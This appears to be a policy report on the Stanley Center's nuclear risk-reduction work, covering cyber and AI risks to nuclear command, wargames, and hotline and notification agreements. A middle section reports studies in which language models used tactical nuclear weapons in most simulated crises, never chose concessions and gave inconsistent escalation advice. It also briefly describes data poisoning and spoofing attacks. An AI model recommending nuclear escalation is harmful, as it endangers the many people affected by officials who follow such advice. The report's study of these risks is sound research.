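The Stanley Center addressed cyber attack as part of its other work. The Qatar case had involved a hacked news agency, while the 2019 workshop considered attacks on military systems. Participants discussed ordinary hacking and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false examples in an AI system's training data. Users who do not understand a system could miss errors caused by either method, and the more they trust the system, the less likely they are to check. Scharre also describes spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a trained system inputs designed to mislead it.

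While the center and its partners were discussing these dangers, researchers at the Hoover Institution and the Naval War College were running a game to test how people would react to them. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports results from 580 players in 115 teams, who played between May 2018 and May 2020 at places including Stanford, Norway, Argentina and a meeting of Indian and Pakistani experts in Bangkok. About 71 percent of the players were American. More than half described themselves as senior professionals, 16 percent had nuclear expertise, and some were students.

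Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor over a border region. In the first scenario the neighbor stirred up an uprising and sent in security forces. In the second it invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces. The researchers assigned the teams at random to four groups:

- Some had a cyber weapon that could probably cut off the neighbor's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and knew that the neighbor had the same weapon against them.
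- Some had the weapon and no weakness of their own.
- Some had the weakness and no weapon.
- A control group had neither.

Schneider and colleagues found that fear of cyber attack created no immediate incentive to strike first, contrary to Spindel's second pathway, which implied that teams with only the weakness would be the quickest to use nuclear weapons. The weakness did push teams towards predelegation or automated launch, which they saw as ways to keep their deterrent working. The cyber weapon had a more dangerous effect because teams that had it became overconfident and planned more aggressive counterforce campaigns.

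These results are good evidence against the simplest "use it or lose it" argument, especially since the researchers made the threat far worse than a real one would probably be. An attack is unlikely to disable a whole arsenal unless the command network is highly centralized and has few backups. The results are more consistent with Spindel's worries about counterforce and accidents, although they suggest that part of the danger comes from the state that thinks it can carry out an attack rather than the state that fears one.

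The game had no live opponent and only one move per scenario, so no team actually saw its forces disappear. Few of the players had ever held power, and none risked anything by showing restraint. These problems should affect the comparison between groups less than they affect any estimate of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons.

### Language models in simulated crises

Scharre described the AI of 2019 as narrow, able to do only the tasks people had programmed or trained it to do. General-purpose language models can now analyze a crisis, predict a rival's next move and recommend a response, and defense ministries have begun to use them. Scharre worried that software would break down in an unfamiliar situation, but what a model recommends when it analyzes the situation correctly now matters too.

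In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three models at King's College London: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one without telling the opponent it was an accident.

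At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had picked a severe but lesser step. No model selected any of the eight options that involved a concession. The models de-escalated only by reducing the violence.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This looks like the pressure to act before it is too late that Spindel described, and that Schneider and colleagues did not find in people. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the story. Nothing follows the last turn of a game, either, whereas a real leader who escalates to avoid losing still has to live in the country afterwards.

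*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, had much more reassuring results. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and the wording, and asking every question five times, produced about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

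The gap between the two studies arises partly because Payne counted games, which averaged about 31 decisions each, while the benchmark counted individual decisions. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, it would use them in a little under half of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting. Payne's models played to win against an opponent that hit back, while the benchmark asked for advice on a single decision. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole gap. Neither percentage is a fixed property of a model, and a defense ministry that tested a model only with single questions could badly misjudge how it would behave in a long crisis.

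The benchmark's most worrying result is that models often answered the same escalation question inconsistently. All five answers to a question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

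Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research, not limited to nuclear decisions, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. Such results evidently depend a good deal on the test, and newer models have since replaced many of the models used in all these studies.

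### Whether leaders would defer to a machine

None of these experiments shows that a model's advice would change what a leader does. One could argue that it never would, because no president would let software make a decision as important as whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, and leaders have strong political reasons to mean it.

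The argument is convincing for the launch order itself but much weaker for the warnings and assessments that come before it. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft although people were supervising them. Scharre also cites an experiment in which people followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building, even after the experimenters told them it was broken. Kozyulin thinks officials could hand threat assessment to a machine as a "purely technical" step without noticing that they had made a political decision.

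Some players in the wargame knowingly turned to automated launch because they feared losing control of their weapons in another way. This is even harder to reconcile with the idea that leaders would never automate launch.

Petrov is the usual example of a person who refused to defer to a warning system. He could do so partly because the system simply reported five missiles, which he could compare with what he knew about nuclear war. An officer today might instead receive a probability, or several fluent paragraphs on why the attack is real, and would have only minutes to find the mistake.

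## Since 2020: risk-reduction agreements, training and the place of technology

After its papers on military AI, the nuclear program returned to an older subject, the practical agreements that keep rivals from misreading each other. The Stanley Center's *Nuclear Weapons*, the program's 2026 statement of goals, describes worsening relations between nuclear rivals and treaties that have lapsed. It mentions emerging technologies as a factor that worsens these dangers. The program favors older remedies: hotlines, agreements to prevent incidents at sea, and risk reduction centers. None of the papers or events featured in the statement is mainly about AI.

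A good argument for this emphasis is that hotlines and notifications have existed for decades, so people can examine how they performed. Much of the center's work on technology, by contrast, described crises that had not happened. But tools from the 1980s may do little about the newer dangers.

### Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

On September 15, 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that send each other official notices about weapons. The American one is in the State Department, and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defense. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023), written for the Stanley Center, assesses the centers' record. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START.

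Under a 1988 agreement, Russia must tell the United States before it tests a long-range missile. Staff in Moscow send the details over a secure link, in a format both governments have approved in advance, so no senior official has to make a phone call. American staff, on duty around the clock, translate the message immediately and pass it to the agencies that need it. Operators test the line every two hours.

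When a satellite then detects the launch, the officers on duty already have an innocent explanation. The notice removes one source of false alarms without requiring better sensors.

In 1983, a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed more ambitious centers that would also help manage crises and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. According to CIA reports from the negotiations, the Americans suggested various roles, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviets insisted on strictly nuclear ones. The centers later took on more subjects. By 2023, the American center was exchanging messages with Russia and more than 50 other partners under 13 treaties and agreements.

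The American center sent and received about 5,000 messages in 2022, nearly all under five agreements, according to counts Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained from its director.

| Agreement | What it covers | Messages in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New START | US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document | Military forces and exercises in Europe | 1,597 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other conventional arms | 899 |
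| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons and related industry | 199 |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Ballistic missiles and space launches | 180 |

These figures show that the centers are busy and reliable, but not that they prevent wars. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence on that point and rely mainly on two episodes.

One example is the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995. Norway had warned the Russian foreign ministry about the launch, but the warning never reached the defense ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have arrived if Norway and Russia had sent such notices through the Russian center. This is a strong example because the centers can prevent information from getting lost between ministries.

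The other is September 11, 2001, when American forces went on higher alert. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the center to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. The message was a sensible precaution, but the attacks were on television worldwide, and Russian leaders would probably have understood the alert anyway.

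Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose extending the system to all five recognized nuclear powers. Britain, France and China would set up centers. The five would begin with briefings on how existing notices work, then agree to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and later build a shared network. Russia and China already have a launch notification agreement, which could serve as a model. The main obstacle is that China is not used to routine messages that senior officials do not supervise.

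### After New START

Most of the drop in the centers' message traffic came before New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending its own notices under the treaty that June. By then the American center had lost its treaty notices, which had made up about two-fifths of its messages the year before.

Neither the centers nor the launch notices depend on New START. In 2023, despite the war in Ukraine, both governments were still committed to exchanging the notices, and operators on both sides were still testing the line. It is unclear whether these practices have continued since the treaty expired.

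The politics have not improved much. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia had offered to observe New START's main limits for another year but never got a formal answer. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. President Trump wanted a new and better treaty. His officials also wanted to address China's growing arsenal, but China refused to join disarmament talks at this stage.

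In June 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Washington had sent some signals about discussing strategic stability but that no such dialogue was under way, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). Two months later the United States and 40 other states urged all countries to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile tests and space launches. The appeal resembled the launch agreement that Gottemoeller and Zhukov wanted the five powers to start with. Russia is one of the two countries with the most experience of such notices, but its foreign ministry called the appeal untenable, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

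### The India–Pakistan non-attack agreement

*Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog 2024), the center's paper on South Asia, examines a 1988 agreement in which India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. One author is from an Indian institute and the other is from a Pakistani university, which gives the paper perspectives that the 2016 Policy Lab lacked.

Pakistan became interested in an agreement in 1981, when Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq and Pakistani leaders feared their own facilities might be next. India worried about Pakistan's new American F-16 aircraft. A huge Indian military exercise in 1986 and 1987 frightened Pakistan further. Prime Ministers Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto oversaw the signing on December 31, 1988.

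The agreement has three articles. The first bans any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation, including power reactors, research reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. The second requires each country to give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every January 1. The third deals with ratification.

Each country gives its list to the other's diplomats, and neither has to publish its own. Nobody inspects the sites or checks that the lists are complete. Akhtar and Neog admit that this makes the practical value of the lists impossible to judge. They later write that the exchange allows "a certain kind of verification", but it shows only that each government is still willing to take part.

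They attribute the agreement's survival to its narrow aims, and warn that extending it to dams or terrorist threats could make it unworkable. They give good evidence that the agreement has lasted, but weaker evidence that it has prevented attacks. India and Pakistan might have spared each other's reactors without it, since fallout could cross the border and the victim could retaliate in kind. The University of Maryland's *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* also finds consistent compliance, and attributes the agreement's success to a balance between reassurance and deterrence.

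The fighting in May 2025 was a harder test. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that India struck air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles" and that both sides took steps to avoid escalation, according to Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

India may also have hit Kirana Hills, a Pakistani nuclear facility near the Sargodha air base. General Anil Chauhan, India's former defense chief, said in August 2026 that India did not target it deliberately. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), he explained that India had sent a loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of a target and then dives, to look for radars near Sargodha. It may have found none and come down on the facility.

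If Chauhan is right, the strike probably did not break the agreement, which covers only actions "aimed at" causing damage. The bases are harder to classify. The agreement does not mention missiles or aircraft, but it covers sites that hold nuclear material "in any form", which could include warheads. Outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan had put any of these places on its list.

The exchange has continued. Diplomats handed over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi on January 1, 2026, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that this was the 35th consecutive exchange. This supports Akhtar and Neog's claim that the routine can outlast a crisis, but the episode also shows how close fighting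 can come to nuclear sites while the routine continues.

Akhtar and Neog suggest the agreement as a model for places such as the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces attacked and captured in 2022. The comparison has limits. India and Pakistan both gain from restraint because each has facilities the other could bomb, and their agreement does not address an army seizing and occupying a plant.

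### Auditing, training and memory

The center has also looked for ways to tell whether such measures work. It held an Exploratory Workshop on Auditing Risk Reduction, apparently on June 27–29, 2023, according to an older Stanley Center program page. Participants in two center workshops that summer commented on Gottemoeller and Zhukov's paper, which contains one practical idea for an audit, which is to measure how quickly the centers translate routine messages and get them to the right agencies. That would test how well the centers handle messages, though the reduction in risk still depends on who reads them and how they react.

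Much of the program's other work is training. The Stanley Center's Accelerator Initiative began in 2019 for women early in their careers in nuclear, security or technology policy, and is now also open to nonbinary people. Members attend the center's nuclear policy meetings for two years, with their travel paid. The initiative has had 25 members in six cohorts.

Each of the first five members wrote a paper on nuclear weapons and emerging technology. Kenausis (2020), in *Next Gen on Nukes and Tech*, interviewed them about their subjects:

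- Jen Spindel, who also wrote the introduction to the UN volume on military AI, studied how beliefs about cyber weapons affect nuclear stability.
- Sylvia Mishra argued that new technologies could shorten decision times in South Asia and make nuclear use more likely.
- Kathryn Dura looked at 3D printing and other advanced manufacturing in the American nuclear weapons complex.
- Grace Liu explored whether images that record many wavelengths of light could reveal uranium production.
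- Chantell Murphy examined what happens when the public can do analysis that only intelligence agencies used to do.

The focus for 2026 and 2027 is nuclear risk reduction, with no mention of technology. This is probably the clearest sign that the program's emphasis has changed. Some members still bring expertise in technology. One in the fifth cohort works on emerging technologies at NATO, and another worked on responsible military use of AI at the State Department. The members' careers are not evidence that the initiative works, because the center selects people who are already doing well.

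Murphy pointed out that the "public" in open-source analysis is often a small group of mostly Western specialists whom nobody vets and who answer only to themselves. The center has since gathered such analysts at an event called Open Source Intelligence IRL, where they chose nuclear problems, designed the research and worked on the answers together. Bringing them together is sensible because analysts who know each other can check a doubtful finding before it spreads.

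The center also collects the memories of people who negotiated or carried out agreements. Its *Adventures in Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) publishes their stories, along with more than twenty oral histories recorded with BASIC, a British-American security institute. Younger researchers, several of them Accelerator members, train in oral history and conduct the interviews. People tend to remember their own part favorably, so the interviews are uncertain evidence about why an agreement succeeded. They are more useful for details that official documents leave out, such as how negotiators solved a practical problem. These details matter more now that the United States and Russia are hardly negotiating.

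### Whether these tools fit AI

Missile tests are well suited to notification because they happen at a known time and place, and the other side's sensors can confirm them. Notification is harder to apply to adding AI to a command system, because software changes with every update and it is not obvious what a government would have to report, or when. Satellites cannot detect the change, and governments would hesitate to describe their systems because a description could help an attacker.

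Inspecting software is no easier. In the center's story about an experiment on the Black Sea, a visitor recalls sitting on a Soviet launch tube and confirming the warhead's position with a Geiger counter. No instrument can check software that way. Even if a government let inspectors study its code, it could install a different version after they left. Language models may also give different answers to the same escalation question, so a short test could easily miss a dangerous answer.

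Cyber security is the nearest precedent for a channel on AI. The United States and Russia began exchanging notices about cyber incidents through their centers in 2013, and the American center also shares information with other members of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe. But the message counts list only 26 cyber notices from 2017 through 2022. An AI channel might be used just as little, because governments rarely want to tell a rival about a weakness.

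Notifications look more promising for accidents. When an autonomous weapon strikes the wrong target, the mistake is visible, and the government that launched it has a strong reason to explain. Kirana Hills may have been such a case, and Chauhan's account came 15 months after the fighting. A government could send a message like Armitage's within minutes, saying that a weapon had malfunctioned and that no attack on a nuclear site was under way. The enemy might not believe it, but if both sides used the channel regularly, the enemy would at least know that the message was authentic.

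Most agreements on AI in nuclear command so far have been promises about human control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the India–Pakistan agreement, this promise is short and narrow and does not provide for inspections. But an attack on a reactor would be obvious, while a government could hand part of its warning or targeting process to software without anyone outside knowing. The promise also does not cover the warnings and assessments that come before the final decision.

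SIPRI asked for more in 2020, recommending that nuclear-armed states be more open about military AI and discuss concrete limits on its use in their nuclear forces. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia did not support it. Openness is a more realistic request than limits, because a government can explain its rules and testing standards without revealing its code, while limits would require some way to detect cheating.

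The three largest nuclear powers have since taken up the subject. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cites a report that negotiators were working on limits to AI in nuclear command before a November summit in Shenzhen. They had turned to the issue partly because Ukraine and North Korea had largely dropped off the agenda. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no arms control commitments.

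The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", because an officer who has seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is still involved.

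The Institute for Security and Technology, a California policy institute with a program on AI and nuclear command, is better placed than the Stanley Center to work out what such words should require and what a government could reveal about its software without exposing it to attack. It also developed Catalink, a design for a crisis communications network that would work when ordinary ones fail. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest Catalink as a topic for one of their five-power briefings. The Stanley Center knows more than the institute about how officials agree on a format, keep a line staffed through a war and train their successors. An agreement on AI would need these skills too, but only after someone had decided what the messages should contain.
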